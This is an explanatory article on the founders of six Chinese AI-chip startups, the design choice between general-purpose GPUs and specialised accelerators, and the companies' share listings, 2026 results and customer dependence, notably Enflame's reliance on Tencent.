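# Founders of Chinese AI-chip startups who came from Nvidia, AMD and Google

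## Who the six founders are and what they did before

Between 2018 and 2020, six entrepreneurs started Chinese companies to design chips that train and run artificial-intelligence (AI) models. They are Zhang Jianzhong of Moore Threads, Chen Weiliang of MetaX, Zhang Wen of Biren, Zhao Lidong of Enflame, Qian Jun of Vastai and Yang Gongyifan of Zhonghao Xinying. Five had worked at Nvidia, AMD or Google. Zhang Wen, a lawyer by training, came from the Chinese AI company SenseTime.

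Their companies matter because Nvidia, the American firm that dominates AI chips, has retreated from China, and its former customers there need other suppliers. Investors and journalists often call Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame the "four little dragons". *AI chip designer Biren’s shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (Cha and Li, 2026) describes the group as contenders for the market share that Nvidia left behind. In *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (Global Times, 2026), the economist Yang Delong says that Chinese firms are increasingly buying from domestic suppliers.

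The companies are still small. Bernstein Research estimated that MetaX had about 1% of China's AI-chip market in 2024, according to Xu's *China's MetaX debuts as homegrown GPU makers rush to market*. A September 2026 article from the technology news site TMTPost, *「GPU四小龙」齐聚科创板，最后登陆的燧原成色如何？*, gave Enflame a share of 1.7%. Larger Chinese groups such as Huawei compete for the same customers. But Xu cites a Frost & Sullivan forecast that the market will grow almost tenfold, from 142.5 billion yuan in 2024 to 1.34 trillion in 2029, so even a small share could support a large company.

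### The chips, the software and the factories

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, were first built to draw images. Drawing an image means calculating the colour of millions of points, and a chip with many small cores can work on many of them at once. The same hardware suits AI because neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices, and add up the results, and these multiplications can also run in parallel. Moore Threads' fourth-generation chip has 8,192 graphics cores and another 512 for matrix arithmetic, according to the company's listing prospectus (摩尔线程, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, 2025).

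A company that sells mainly to AI users can leave graphics hardware out of its chips. According to MetaX's draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), a general-purpose GPU keeps the basic GPU design, drops the hardware that speeds up graphics, and adds instructions for the arithmetic that AI needs. Moore Threads instead makes a "full-function GPU" that handles AI, graphics, scientific computing and video on one chip.

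A specialised accelerator has circuits designed around a narrow set of calculations, which saves power and lowers the cost of each calculation. However, nobody can change those circuits after manufacture if AI models come to need something else. The best-known example is the tensor processing unit, or TPU, which Google built for its own machine-learning work. The name now also covers other companies' chips built on the same principle. TMTPost points out that such a design makes financial sense only at large volumes, so its makers tend to be AI giants or to have one very large customer.

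Nvidia's position also depends on CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, because developers wrote most AI software for CUDA first. A customer who switches to another maker's chips needs the new supplier to provide a close imitation of CUDA, or must pay engineers to adapt the code. For Enflame's customers, according to TMTPost, adapting the code usually involves work on several layers of software, from the frameworks in which programmers write AI models to the programs that coordinate many chips.

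Buyers use the chips for training and inference, and a chip can do one well and the other poorly. Training runs large amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions. Training a leading model can occupy a cluster of thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, so the links between the chips and the reliability of the whole cluster matter as much as the speed of each chip. For inference, buyers care more about response time, power consumption and price.

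Like Nvidia, the six companies design chips but own no chip factory. They depend on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The most important are TSMC in Taiwan and, within China, SMIC. The Moore Threads prospectus describes the manufacturing steps. The company sends the foundry a file with the chip's physical layout. The foundry picks a manufacturing process and makes a set of masks, which are plates that carry the circuit pattern. It uses them to print and etch the pattern onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, forming transistors and the metal wiring between them. Other contractors then package and test the chips and mount them on boards. Chips of the same design can differ in clock speed by 100 megahertz, so the testers sort them into grades.

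A chip's masks and layout are made for one foundry's process, so changing foundries is slow and expensive. A designer that loses access to its foundry may be unable to produce chips from a finished design. The foundry and other suppliers can also ask for payment in advance. Moore Threads' prepayments to suppliers rose from 47.5 million yuan at the end of 2022 to 1.13 billion in mid-2025, partly because its orders grew and partly because it had to book ahead. MetaX warned investors that capacity shortages or trade restrictions at its suppliers could seriously impair its deliveries, Taipei Times reported.

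Four of the six companies have listed their shares. Moore Threads was the first, and Pandaily's *Moore Threads Lists on STAR Market, Becomes China’s First Public GPU Company* (2025) covers its debut on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies.

| Founder | Came from | Company | City | Founded | Type of chip | First listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jianzhong | Nvidia | Moore Threads | Beijing | June 2020 | Full-function GPU | STAR Market, 5 December 2025 |
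| Chen Weiliang | AMD | MetaX | Shanghai | September 2020 | General-purpose GPU | STAR Market, 17 December 2025 |
| Zhang Wen | SenseTime | Biren | Shanghai | 2019 | General-purpose GPU | Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 |
| Zhao Lidong | AMD, then Tsinghua Unigroup | Enflame | Shanghai | March 2018 | Specialised accelerator | STAR Market, 11 September 2026 |
| Qian Jun | AMD | Vastai | Shanghai | 2018 | Specialised inference accelerator; also a GPU for cloud graphics | Unlisted at the end of 2025 |
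| Yang Gongyifan | Google | Zhonghao Xinying | Hangzhou | 2018 | TPU | Agreed with investors to list by the end of 2026 |

### What each founder brought

Zhang Jianzhong made his career in sales and management, although press accounts tend to present the founders as engineers who took American know-how home. According to the Moore Threads prospectus, he started in 1990 as a researcher in the computer laboratory of an institute for metallurgical automation, moved to Hewlett-Packard's Chinese company in 1992 as a product general manager, and from 2001 ran a Dell division in China that served global customers. He worked at Nvidia from April 2006 to September 2020, as a global vice-president and general manager for Greater China.

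Those dates span a little over 14 years. Ngo (2025), in *Founder of Moore Threads, China’s ‘Nvidia,’ becomes billionaire after blockbuster IPO*, also gives 14, while The Edge Singapore gives 15. It is less clear whether he ran the China business that whole time. The prospectus lists both titles for the entire period, but zhangxinyue (2025) says he joined in 2006 and was promoted to them later.

Moore Threads was legally established on 11 June 2020, while Zhang was still at Nvidia. It began operating that October according to the prospectus, or in September according to zhangxinyue. Zhang's wife, Liu Shanshan, held the title of general manager until November 2023, although Zhang had helped run the company since it began operating. He took over the title when he began to hold shares directly.

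Two of his three co-founders also came from the commercial side of Nvidia. Zhou Yuan had spent 16 years there and was a senior director for what the company calls its market ecosystem, and Wang Dong had been a sales director. The third, Zhang Yubo, is an engineer who designed GPU architecture at Nvidia from 2013 to 2017 and then worked for Pony AI, a self-driving company. Below the founders, Yang Shangshan, who heads software development, was a GPU architect at Nvidia for more than eight years. Ma Fengxiang, who heads chip development, had never worked there and came from the Chinese chip companies Vimicro and Horizon Robotics. So Moore Threads gained at least as much knowledge of Chinese customers and GPU software from Nvidia as knowledge of chip design.

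Chen Weiliang spent 13 or 14 years (accounts differ) in Shanghai at AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs. He founded MetaX in September 2020 with two other AMD veterans, Peng Li and Yang Jian, who are now its chief technology officers. Taipei Times describes Peng as one of AMD's first female Chinese scientists, and says three more former AMD colleagues, Chen Yang, Zhou Jun and Wang Ding, hold senior posts at MetaX.

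In its draft prospectus, MetaX credits its three founders with nearly twenty years each in GPUs and chip design. It also says that in 2020 they saw AI moving from small models that classify things to large ones that generate text and images. MetaX wrote this for investors in 2025, after the shift had happened, so it is weak evidence of what the founders expected in 2020.

Among the founders for whom figures are available, Qian Jun has designed chips the longest. Clarke, in *China's Vastai launches 7nm GPU for AI, visual apps*, credits him with 25 years in the field, including 13 on networking chips at Cisco and nine on GPUs at AMD. At AMD he led the Chinese team that designed its first graphics processor and first AI chip on a 7-nanometre process, then a very advanced generation of manufacturing. Qian founded Vastai (瀚博半导体) in 2018 with Louis Zhang, a video specialist who had been an AMD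 Fellow, a senior technical rank. The founders' backgrounds help explain why Vastai's products combine AI with video processing.

Yang Gongyifan (also written Yanggong Yifan) is the only one of the six from Google. He worked on chip architecture there and at Oracle, and contributed to the second, third and fourth versions of the TPU, according to TrendForce's *China’s Zhonghao Xinying Claims TPU 1.5× Faster than NVIDIA A100* (2025), which cites the South China Morning Post. His share of the work is unclear from the report, and many engineers work on each Google chip. Still, of the six founders, he has built the product most similar to his earlier work. He started Zhonghao Xinying (中昊芯英) in 2018 with Zheng Hanxun, its chief technology officer, who had worked in chip design at Oracle and at Samsung's research centre in Austin, Texas.

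Zhao Lidong's background falls between those of the managers and the designers. He studied electronic engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then spent more than two decades in Silicon Valley's semiconductor industry, becoming a senior director of product engineering at AMD. Product engineers get finished designs into reliable mass production, which is a different skill from inventing the architecture. In 2014 he returned to China to join Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate with ties to the university, and rose to vice-president. In March 2018, aged 51, he founded Enflame with Zhang Yalin, a former AMD colleague, in a temporary office of less than 100 square metres in Shanghai.

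TMTPost suggests that Zhao's age was an advantage, because chips take years to earn back their cost and investors prefer founders with long experience and good connections. His university class alone produced the founders of several listed chip companies. Under a formal agreement between the two men, Zhang Yalin, the chief executive, has the main say over staff, products and research, and Zhao, the chairman, has the final say over fundraising and strategy.

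Zhang Wen was a lawyer and executive, not a chip engineer returning from Nvidia or AMD. He has a law degree from Harvard and an MBA from Columbia, and he practised mergers and acquisitions law in the United States for years. After returning to China he helped to set up a large maker of LED chips, which produce light and have little in common with processors, and served as its chief executive. He then became president of SenseTime, best known for its image-recognition software. The University of Hong Kong gives this career on its page for him as an adjunct teacher, HKU ICB's *Mr Wen Zhang*. At SenseTime he came to know AI companies from the perspective of a buyer of computing power, and his legal work had taught him how to put a deal together.

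Zhang therefore had to recruit GPU designers when he founded Biren in 2019. Two of them count as co-founders. Jiao Guofang had worked on GPUs at Qualcomm, the American maker of phone chips. Xu Lingjie had worked at both Nvidia and AMD, so the founding team's link to those two companies is Xu, not Zhang.

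## The case for building a general-purpose GPU: Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren

The first argument for building a GPU is that if it works much like Nvidia's, customers can move their existing programs to it with fairly modest changes. A GPU can also do work its designers didn't anticipate, because its cores carry out whatever instructions a programmer writes. This matters in AI, where researchers may publish a new way of handling long documents a year after a chip goes on sale. Programmers can usually support the new method on a GPU by writing new code, but a specialised accelerator's fixed circuits may not allow this. Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren all build on these arguments, but they disagree about how much a GPU should do.

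### Zhang Jianzhong's argument for a single chip

In a September 2026 interview with China News Service, Zhang Jianzhong took the argument furthest, saying China needed full-function GPUs to reduce its dependence on imports. When he left Nvidia in 2020, China imported nearly all its high-end GPUs. If Chinese companies made only AI chips, he argued, the country would still have to buy graphics chips abroad, and its industry would still be at risk. He preferred to solve all the problems with a single chip. He also expects future applications to need AI, graphics and simulation together. For instance, a robot developer may train control software inside a simulated world, which requires physics, graphics and AI calculations.

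The supply argument is incomplete because China could also meet its need for domestic graphics chips by making them separately from AI chips. MetaX leaves graphics hardware out of its AI chips, but its product range also covers graphics rendering, according to 凤凰网科技's *国产GPU厂商沐曦股份筹划赴港上市，募集资金将用于研发新一代通用GPU* (2026). Biren concentrates on chips for data centres. Zhang himself told the interviewer that he expects many technical approaches to flourish.

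The case for one chip depends on customers wanting the functions together, or on savings from developing one architecture instead of several. Customers have hardly tested that case yet. Bu (卜, 2026) reports in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* that demand for AI computing drove Moore Threads' growth in 2026. A data centre that only runs AI models has little use for circuits that draw images.

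### What compatibility with CUDA saves a customer

A program for Nvidia's chips contains routines that run on the GPU and calls to Nvidia's libraries for common jobs such as multiplying matrices. A compiler turns the routines into machine instructions that run only on Nvidia's chips. But a rival can write a compiler that accepts the same source code, and libraries that offer the same functions. The customer then recompiles the program, tests it and fixes what breaks, which takes far less work than rewriting it. Moore Threads calls its software platform MUSA, and MetaX calls its own MXMACA.

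Code that engineers tuned for Nvidia's memory layout may still run slowly on another chip, even if it runs correctly, and small numerical differences can disrupt a long training run. The supplier also has to catch up whenever Nvidia changes CUDA.

Many customers now avoid most of this work because they never write GPU code. They download an open model and run it with vLLM or SGLang, two widely used open-source inference programs. Both projects officially support Moore Threads' hardware, according to a promotional article, 每日经济新闻's *单季营收同比增长逾17倍、提前扭亏为盈！摩尔线程三季报迎来兑现时刻* (2026). Moore Threads also promises to support new models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers on the day of release.

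This convenience weakens the argument for imitating Nvidia, because makers of different kinds of chips can adapt the same programs. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's semiconductor business, says that new programming languages are making CUDA less of a barrier and that leading AI laboratories care less about it than they did two years ago. Huawei has an interest in that view, since its Ascend chips do not follow Nvidia's design.

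Its sales partly support his view, though. TMTPost, which reported Liao's remarks in November 2026, also cited figures from the research firm IDC for AI cards shipped in China in the first half of the year. Nvidia shipped 678,000, Huawei 572,000, and Moore Threads between 50,000 and 100,000. Compatibility may help a small company win customers, but Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, has managed without closely copying Nvidia's approach.

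### The chips and the claims for them

Moore Threads' main AI product is the MTT S5000, a card for both training and inference. The company says the card is on par with mainstream international products, a claim Miao (苗, 2026) relays in *科创板上市八个月后 摩尔线程筹划赴香港IPO*. The promotional article in 每日经济新闻 goes further and claims that an inference system based on the card is better value for money than advanced foreign systems, but it doesn't name a rival or give prices.

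That system splits inference into two stages and runs them on different kinds of hardware. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the user's whole prompt at once, which requires a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decoding, they produce the answer piece by piece and spend much of their time fetching data from memory. An operator can save money by matching each stage to suitable chips, but the result then depends on the whole system and is weak evidence of how the S5000 performs alone.

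Before the 2025 listing, Zhang told investors that the company's products matched or beat international benchmarks on some measures (Xu Wei, 2025, *Moore Threads Soars Over Fivefold as 'China's Nvidia' Makes Shanghai Trading Debut*). In the September 2026 interview, he conceded that Chinese GPUs still trail the world's best and need more time. Both statements can be true, since a chip may lead on one measure and trail overall. The concession deserves more weight because he had no commercial reason to make it.

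MetaX built its business on the C500, a chip for training and inference, and began mass production of its successor, the C600, in May 2026. Li Hai (李海, 2026), in *上半年靠补助盈利，Q3扣非才爆发，沐曦的真拐点来了吗？*, attributes the company's sharp rise in sales that summer to the new chip. He infers this from the timing, but it fits MetaX's explanation that it shipped many more GPUs. 凤凰网科技 reports that by the end of 2025 the company had sold more than 55,000 GPUs and had products in over ten clusters. These figures are more useful to a buyer than a speed claim because they show that other customers have used the chips.

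Biren made the boldest claim of the three when it announced in 2022 that its first GPU, the BR100, had set a world record for computing power, as Cha and Li recall. Such records are usually for peak arithmetic speed, which a chip reaches only when memory and software keep every part of it busy. Sales came slowly. Biren's revenue was about 500,000 yuan in 2022 and 337 million in 2024, according to Caixin's *Cash-Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025). The US imposed restrictions on the company in October 2023, and it is hard to tell how well the BR100 would have sold without them. By the end of 2025 Biren had three AI chips on sale and planned to launch another, the BR20X, in 2026.

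### The planned cluster with JD Cloud

Moore Threads' most ambitious project is a cluster of 100,000 GPUs for JD Cloud, the cloud-computing business of the online retailer JD.com. JD Cloud announced the plan in September 2026. It intends to use the cluster for training, inference and AI for robots, and to rent capacity to other companies, according to TechNode's *JD Cloud plans 100,000-GPU computing cluster powered by Moore Threads* (2026). JD Cloud called it the first deployment of Chinese GPUs on this scale at a major Chinese AI cloud provider. If the cluster is built in full, it will need at least as many cards as Moore Threads shipped in the first half of 2026.

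Moore Threads' existing clusters reach about 10,000 cards, and Zhang told China News Service that reaching 100,000 is much more than ten times as hard. One reason is reliability, because the cards in a training run work in step and a single failure can stop all of them until the system restarts from its last saved state. If each card failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four and a half hours, and one of 100,000 about every 26 minutes. Zhang wants such clusters to run stably for the three to six months that he says a very large model needs.

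This would be a serious test of the general-purpose argument, because a cloud provider rents computing power to many customers with different programs, who would soon find out how much of their Nvidia software still works. But JD Cloud has only announced an intention, and neither company has yet shown a working cluster of that size.

### Early money and the share listings

Xu Wei reports that Moore Threads raised about 10 billion yuan after its founding in 2020. Its more than 60 major investors include Tencent, ByteDance, the venture firm HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and Shenzhen Capital Group. Zhang has still kept control. He directly owns 9.41% of the shares, and Bu estimates that he, the allied partnerships and the staff shareholding vehicles together hold more than 30%.

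Biren depended even more on outside money. Over three years it spent more than six times its revenue on research, according to Caixin, and it lined up 23 cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a public offering opens. MetaX was also still losing money when it listed. According to *Chinese AI Chipmaker MetaX Skyrockets in Shanghai Stock Market Debut* (Dou, 2025), the company blamed Nvidia's long dominance and the late start of Chinese companies, which had to spend heavily on research and finding customers.

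All three listings drew enormous demand:

| Company | First day of trading | Shares sold and offer price | Money raised | First-day rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 5 December 2025 | 70 million at 114.28 yuan | About 8 billion yuan | 425% |
| MetaX | 17 December 2025 | 40.1 million at 104.66 yuan | About 4.2 billion yuan | 693% |
| Biren | 2 January 2026 | HK$19.60 a share | US$717 million | 76% |

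Investors paid a high price for Moore Threads' expected growth. The company had about 470 million shares after its offering. At the offering price of 114.28 yuan, they were worth about 54 billion yuan, or 36 times the company's 2025 revenue of 1.506 billion yuan. The shares closed their first day at 600.50 yuan, which valued the company at 282 billion yuan, or 187 times revenue.

The company raised 8 billion yuan by selling 70 million new shares at the offer price. Those shares were worth 42 billion yuan by the close, and the gain went to the investors who had obtained them in the offering. Early investors did even better. Shenzhen Minghao, the largest outside shareholder, had invested 80 million yuan, and its 4.24% stake was worth 2.3 billion yuan at the offer price and about 12 billion at the close.

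### Results in 2026

The companies' half-year and third-quarter reports are the first real test of these valuations. Yicai Global's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* compares the half-year figures. Hong Kong does not require quarterly accounts, so Biren's figures end in June.

| Yuan | Moore Threads | MetaX | Biren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half | 1.74 billion | 1.32 billion | 1.24 billion |
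| Net profit or loss, first half | −11.6 million | 612 million | −377 million |
| Research spending, first half | 769 million | 525 million | 804 million |
| Revenue, nine months | 3.29 billion | 2.82 billion | |
| Net profit, nine months | 37.7 million | 639 million | |
| Profit excluding one-off items, nine months | −131 million | 259 million | |
| Cash flow from operations, nine months | −3.31 billion | −1.34 billion | |

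Much of the profit that makes MetaX look like the clear winner came from its stakes in other companies in its supply chain. The finance site 凤凰网财经 (Ifeng Finance) reports in *沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026) that MetaX made 543 million yuan from financial assets over the first nine months, with gains of 926 million in the first half and a loss of 383 million in the third quarter. Without one-off items, MetaX lost 49 million in the first half and earned 308 million in the third quarter. The chip business therefore improved, even though headline profit fell from 612 million in the first half to 27 million in the third quarter.

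Moore Threads made its first quarterly profit excluding one-off items, 20 million yuan on revenue of 1.55 billion. The margin was thin, but the profit came ahead of the company's 2027 target. Over the nine months, operating costs still slightly exceeded revenue, and Bu points out that the company needed investment gains and other income to show a profit.

Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, also fell, from 62% in the first nine months of 2025 to 54% in the same period of 2026. The half-year and nine-month accounts together imply a margin of about 50% in the third quarter. Lower prices, more expensive supplies or a different mix of products could explain the decline.

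The cash figures are more worrying. At the end of September Moore Threads held inventory worth 3.36 billion yuan, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year, according to Yicai. Cost of goods sold is a fairer comparison, because companies value inventory at cost, and by that measure Moore Threads had enough for about 13 months of sales at the third quarter's pace. It had also paid suppliers 2.6 billion yuan in advance. The company says it is expanding production and building up strategic reserves. This makes sense for a chip designer with uncertain access to factories, but some of the inventory will lose value if customers move on to newer chips.

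MetaX has a milder form of the same problem. In nine months it collected 2.67 billion yuan from customers and paid 2.59 billion for goods and services, which left far too little to cover 840 million in wages. Its advance payments reached 2.31 billion yuan, nearly three times their level at the start of the year.

Biren's revenue rose almost twentyfold from a very low base in the first half of 2025, and its loss shrank by 76%. It now sells nearly as much as MetaX did in the same half-year. Biren does not try to cover every use of a GPU, yet it spent more on research than Moore Threads, so at least in these accounts, Moore Threads' full-function design has not cost visibly more to develop.

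### Falling shares and the Hong Kong plans

Share prices fell even as sales grew. Moore Threads peaked at 941.08 yuan on its fifth trading day. On 7 September 2026 it fell 20% to 415.48 yuan, the largest one-day drop the STAR Market allows. Yicai Global's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker's First Share Unlock* links the fall to the end of a lock-up, a period in which certain investors may not sell. The unlock freed 25.8 million shares, 5.5% of the total. Another 185.9 million, almost 40% of the company, become tradable on 7 December.

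The lock-up cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two companies' shares fell as well. MetaX fell from 1,033 yuan in July to 450 at the end of October, and by mid-November Biren had lost nearly 70% from its peak. Even at its September low, Moore Threads was worth about 49 times its revenue for the twelve months to the end of September, so investors were still counting on years of rapid growth.

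MetaX's management has tried to reassure investors. In October its chairman, Chen Weiliang, proposed that the company buy back 100 million to 200 million yuan of its own shares, roughly 0.1% of its market value. MetaX also plans to award shares to 876 employees if revenue reaches 6 billion yuan in 2027, according to Ifeng Finance's *暴跌超50%！1800亿GPU巨头，最新财报来了* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 2.82 billion yuan, of which 1.5 billion came in the third quarter. Four quarters at that pace would meet the target.

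Both Shanghai-listed companies want to raise more money in Hong Kong, and MetaX is further along. Its board approved a sale of H shares in June 2026, limited to 5% of the enlarged company before any extra allotment. The plan needed two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting on 29 June and clearance from mainland and Hong Kong regulators, according to the meeting papers of 沐曦股份 (MetaX, 2026). By late July the company had filed confidentially and hoped to list by the end of the year, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing* (Chan, 2026). Its shares have since fallen, so a 5% sale would raise less than 10 billion yuan at the end-October price, compared with about 22 billion at July's peak.

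On 7 August, Moore Threads' board approved its own plan to list in Hong Kong, with no size or timetable, as TechNode reports in *China GPU maker Moore Threads plans Hong Kong listing* (2026). This plan too needed the consent of shareholders and regulators, and the company would have 24 months from the shareholders' vote to complete the share sale. Moore Threads had 5.39 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, 41% less than at the start of the year.

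## The case for building a specialised chip: Enflame, Vastai and Zhonghao Xinying

Enflame, Vastai and Zhonghao Xinying gave up some of the GPU's flexibility to do each AI calculation with less silicon and electricity. The saving matters most in inference, because the operator of a popular AI service repeats similar calculations for every user and tries to keep the cost of each answer low.

Enflame made the case for specialised chips in April 2026, in its reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (*审核问询函之回复报告*). It argued that a company copying Nvidia's design and software can never overtake Nvidia, and that every compatible chip further entrenches CUDA. Enflame also expects demand for its kind of chip to grow, citing a forecast by the consultancy CIC that the world market for inference cards will rise from $47.6 billion in 2024 to $495 billion in 2030. In China, specialised designs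 already made up 57% of the market by value in 2025, compared with 14% abroad, although Huawei is by far the largest Chinese seller.

### How a TPU-style chip works

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights, the model's parameters. Each output is the first input times the first weight in a column, plus the second input times the second weight, and so on. The arithmetic is simple, but reading a number from memory outside the chip can take a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

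A TPU cuts this traffic by arranging its multipliers in a grid, which engineers call a systolic array. Google's first TPU had 256 rows and 256 columns of multipliers. The calculation runs like this:

1. The chip loads one weight into each multiplier, where it stays while a whole batch of inputs passes through.
2. The inputs enter at the left edge, one to a row. Each row starts one clock tick after the row above.
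3. On every tick, each multiplier multiplies its weight by the input that has just arrived and adds the result to a running total from the multiplier above.
4. It passes the input to its neighbour on the right and the new total to its neighbour below.
5. The finished totals, one for each column, come out at the bottom.

The staggered start makes each input meet the right total. The chip reads an input once, and 256 multipliers use it as it travels along the row. The unfinished totals never go back to memory. Multiplying two tables of 256 by 256 numbers takes about 16.8 million multiplications. If each one needed two reads from memory, the chip would make 33.6 million reads. The grid makes only 131,072, one for each number in the tables.

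GPUs don't waste reads on that scale either. They keep data in small memories near their cores, and Nvidia has added specialised matrix units called Tensor Cores. The TPU has simpler control circuits, which leaves more room for multipliers. It loses much of that advantage when the grid is partly empty, as happens with small or irregular tables. It also does poorly when it serves one user at a time, because it loads a full set of weights and uses each only once. Operators avoid this by processing many users' requests together.

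Enflame's chips belong to the same broad family but are not TPUs of this kind. The latest has 24 programmable cores that run the company's own instruction set. The chips are also becoming more like GPUs. The fourth generation added hardware for running many threads at once, and Enflame plans to go further with the fifth. Nvidia's GPUs are meanwhile becoming more specialised, so the two kinds of chip now differ less than their makers' slogans suggest.

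### What customers and makers pay for it

Enflame has already lost money on this approach. It designed its second generation of chips for the image and language models of the time. After ChatGPT appeared, customers wanted chips for much larger models, and at the end of 2023 Enflame wrote down its inventory of second-generation products by 126 million yuan, or 42% of that year's revenue. It told the exchange that software could make the old chips run the new models, but not fast enough to be useful. Specialisation was not the only cause of the loss, since a GPU of the same age with too little memory would also have struggled.

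The drawback for customers is that they have to adapt their software. Enflame says one engineer can adapt a moderately complex CUDA program, such as a camera app's feature for changing clothes with AI, in a day. It says the job has become easier because the market has narrowed from nearly a hundred basic models to about ten, all with a similar structure. Enflame's comparison with competitors gives the same one-day figure for Moore Threads' CUDA-compatible software. If both figures are right, compatibility saves customers very little work, although "moderately complex" could describe very different programs.

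Large internet companies need speed, low cost and constant availability. Enflame told the exchange that these companies place large orders only after working with a supplier for a long time. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, was a large enough customer to justify that effort for Enflame.

### Enflame's dependence on Tencent

The two companies have worked together since 2019. Tencent uses Enflame's cards to turn WeChat voice messages into text, summarise online meetings and recommend advertisements, according to TMTPost. It is also Enflame's largest single shareholder. Enflame's draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), lists the later funding rounds:

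| Round | Date | Money raised (yuan) | Company's value before the round (yuan) | New money from Tencent (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C+ | August 2022 | 700 million | 10.7 billion | None |
| D | September 2023 | 1.66 billion | 12.3 billion for converted loans, 14.1 billion for cash | 450 million |
| D+ | December 2023 | 680 million | 15.9 billion | None |
| D++ | June 2024 | 753 million | 16.6 billion | 300 million |
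| E | December 2024 | 2.72 billion | 17.5 billion | 300 million |

Huang (2026), in *Tencent-Backed AI Chipmaker Enflame Gets Shanghai Bourse’s Go-Ahead...*, reports that Tencent has joined every round since it led the first in August 2018, but the prospectus shows that a state-backed national chip fund supplied all the C+ money and eight other investors funded D+. Tencent provided about 16% of the 6.5 billion yuan Enflame raised in these five rounds, so the company depends on Tencent much more for sales than for capital.

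Tencent accounted for 83.79% of those sales in 2025, according to the prospectus. That figure includes cards that Enflame sold to server makers on Tencent's instructions, with Tencent choosing the product and the price. Press reports give other figures, including 72% and "about 80%". The 72% probably comes from an earlier version of the prospectus, with accounts that ended in September 2025.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
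|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 301 | 722 | 990 |
| Research spending | 1,229 | 1,312 | 1,135 |
| Net loss | 1,665 | 1,510 | 1,164 |
| Tencent's share of revenue | 33.34% | 37.77% | 83.79% |
| Sales to everyone else (approximate) | 200 | 450 | 160 |

The last row is the most worrying, because Enflame's sales to customers other than Tencent fell by almost two-thirds in 2025 even though its total revenue grew by 37%. Most of the drop came from complete computing systems and clusters, which Enflame sells mainly to builders of regional data centres. Revenue from these products fell from 399 million yuan to 128 million. Enflame's subsidiary for projects in Gansu province recorded negative revenue because a customer arranged to return goods.

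A dominant customer can also push down prices, and The Next Web's *Tencent-backed Enflame wins approval for an $888m IPO* describes this as already happening. Enflame's 2025 sales figures are consistent with that. It sold about 66,000 cards and modules, almost three times as many as in 2024, but the average price fell by about 6% to roughly 13,000 yuan. Its gross margin was 31.8%, while Moore Threads made 62% in the first nine months of the same year. Tencent's bargaining power may not be the only reason, because buyers of inference chips generally watch prices closely.

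Enflame argues that its work for Tencent will help it win other customers, because they use many of the same models and software routines. In April it told the exchange that one internet company had ordered a small batch for testing and another was negotiating the terms of a volume order, but it named neither. It expects Tencent's share of sales to stay high for some time. According to The Next Web, Enflame says Tencent wants far more chips than Enflame can supply. That makes a sudden loss of orders less likely in the near term, but leaves few chips for other customers.

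Enflame's revenue has since accelerated, reaching 1.12 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Before its listing, the company forecast revenue of 2.3 billion to 3 billion yuan for the first nine months and a net loss of 700 million to 860 million, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. That implied more revenue in the third quarter than in the first half. Enflame has said it will break even in 2026 or 2027. To do so in 2026, it would need a fourth-quarter profit of at least 700 million yuan to offset the forecast loss, so 2027 looks much more likely.

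### The share listing and the founders' control

Enflame sold 43.04 million shares at 142.18 yuan each in its September 2026 listing, raising 6.12 billion yuan. The shares closed their first day at 397 yuan, up 179%, which valued the company at 171 billion yuan, or 173 times its 2025 revenue. Only 4.16% of the shares were free to trade that day, so a small number of buyers and sellers set the price for the whole company.

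Tencent owned 17.95% of Enflame after the offering. At the closing price, that stake was worth about 31 billion yuan, while Tencent's purchases from Enflame in 2025 came to about 830 million yuan. Tencent therefore had much more to gain from a rise in Enflame's value than from a discount on the cards it bought. Tencent's orders are good evidence that the chips work in a demanding business, but weaker evidence that a buyer without a stake would choose them.

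Tencent does not control the company, however. Zhao Lidong and Zhang Yalin each held 8.96% before the listing, and they control two staff shareholding partnerships that held another 10.21%, which gave them 28.14% of the votes in total. The agreement that divides the final say between them also commits them to vote together, as they have since 2018. If they can't agree on which of them should decide a question, they follow the majority view of the directors who work at the company. Tencent and the other large shareholders have promised not to seek control.

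The founders held 32.51% of the votes in August 2024, according to a filing by the investment bank CICC on Enflame's listing preparations (*首次公开发行股票并上市辅导备案报告*, 2024), and the new shares reduced that to about 25%. Sources differ on which founder is chief executive. TMTPost names Zhang, while the April prospectus names Zhao, the chairman, and lists Zhang as general manager and chief operating officer.

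### Enflame's attempt to move into training

Inference products brought in more than 80% of Enflame's revenue from cards and modules between 2023 and 2025. The company acknowledges that foreign chips still dominate the training of the largest models, where Chinese chips lag in speed, chip-to-chip links and the stability of large clusters. Enflame has a 10,000-card cluster in Qingyang, Gansu, which it built for inference.

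Specialised chips can be good at training. Enflame notes in its prospectus that Google trained its Gemini 3 model on TPUs. But Google designs the chip, the software and the model itself, so it can fit each to the others, while Enflame has to do that work with customers.

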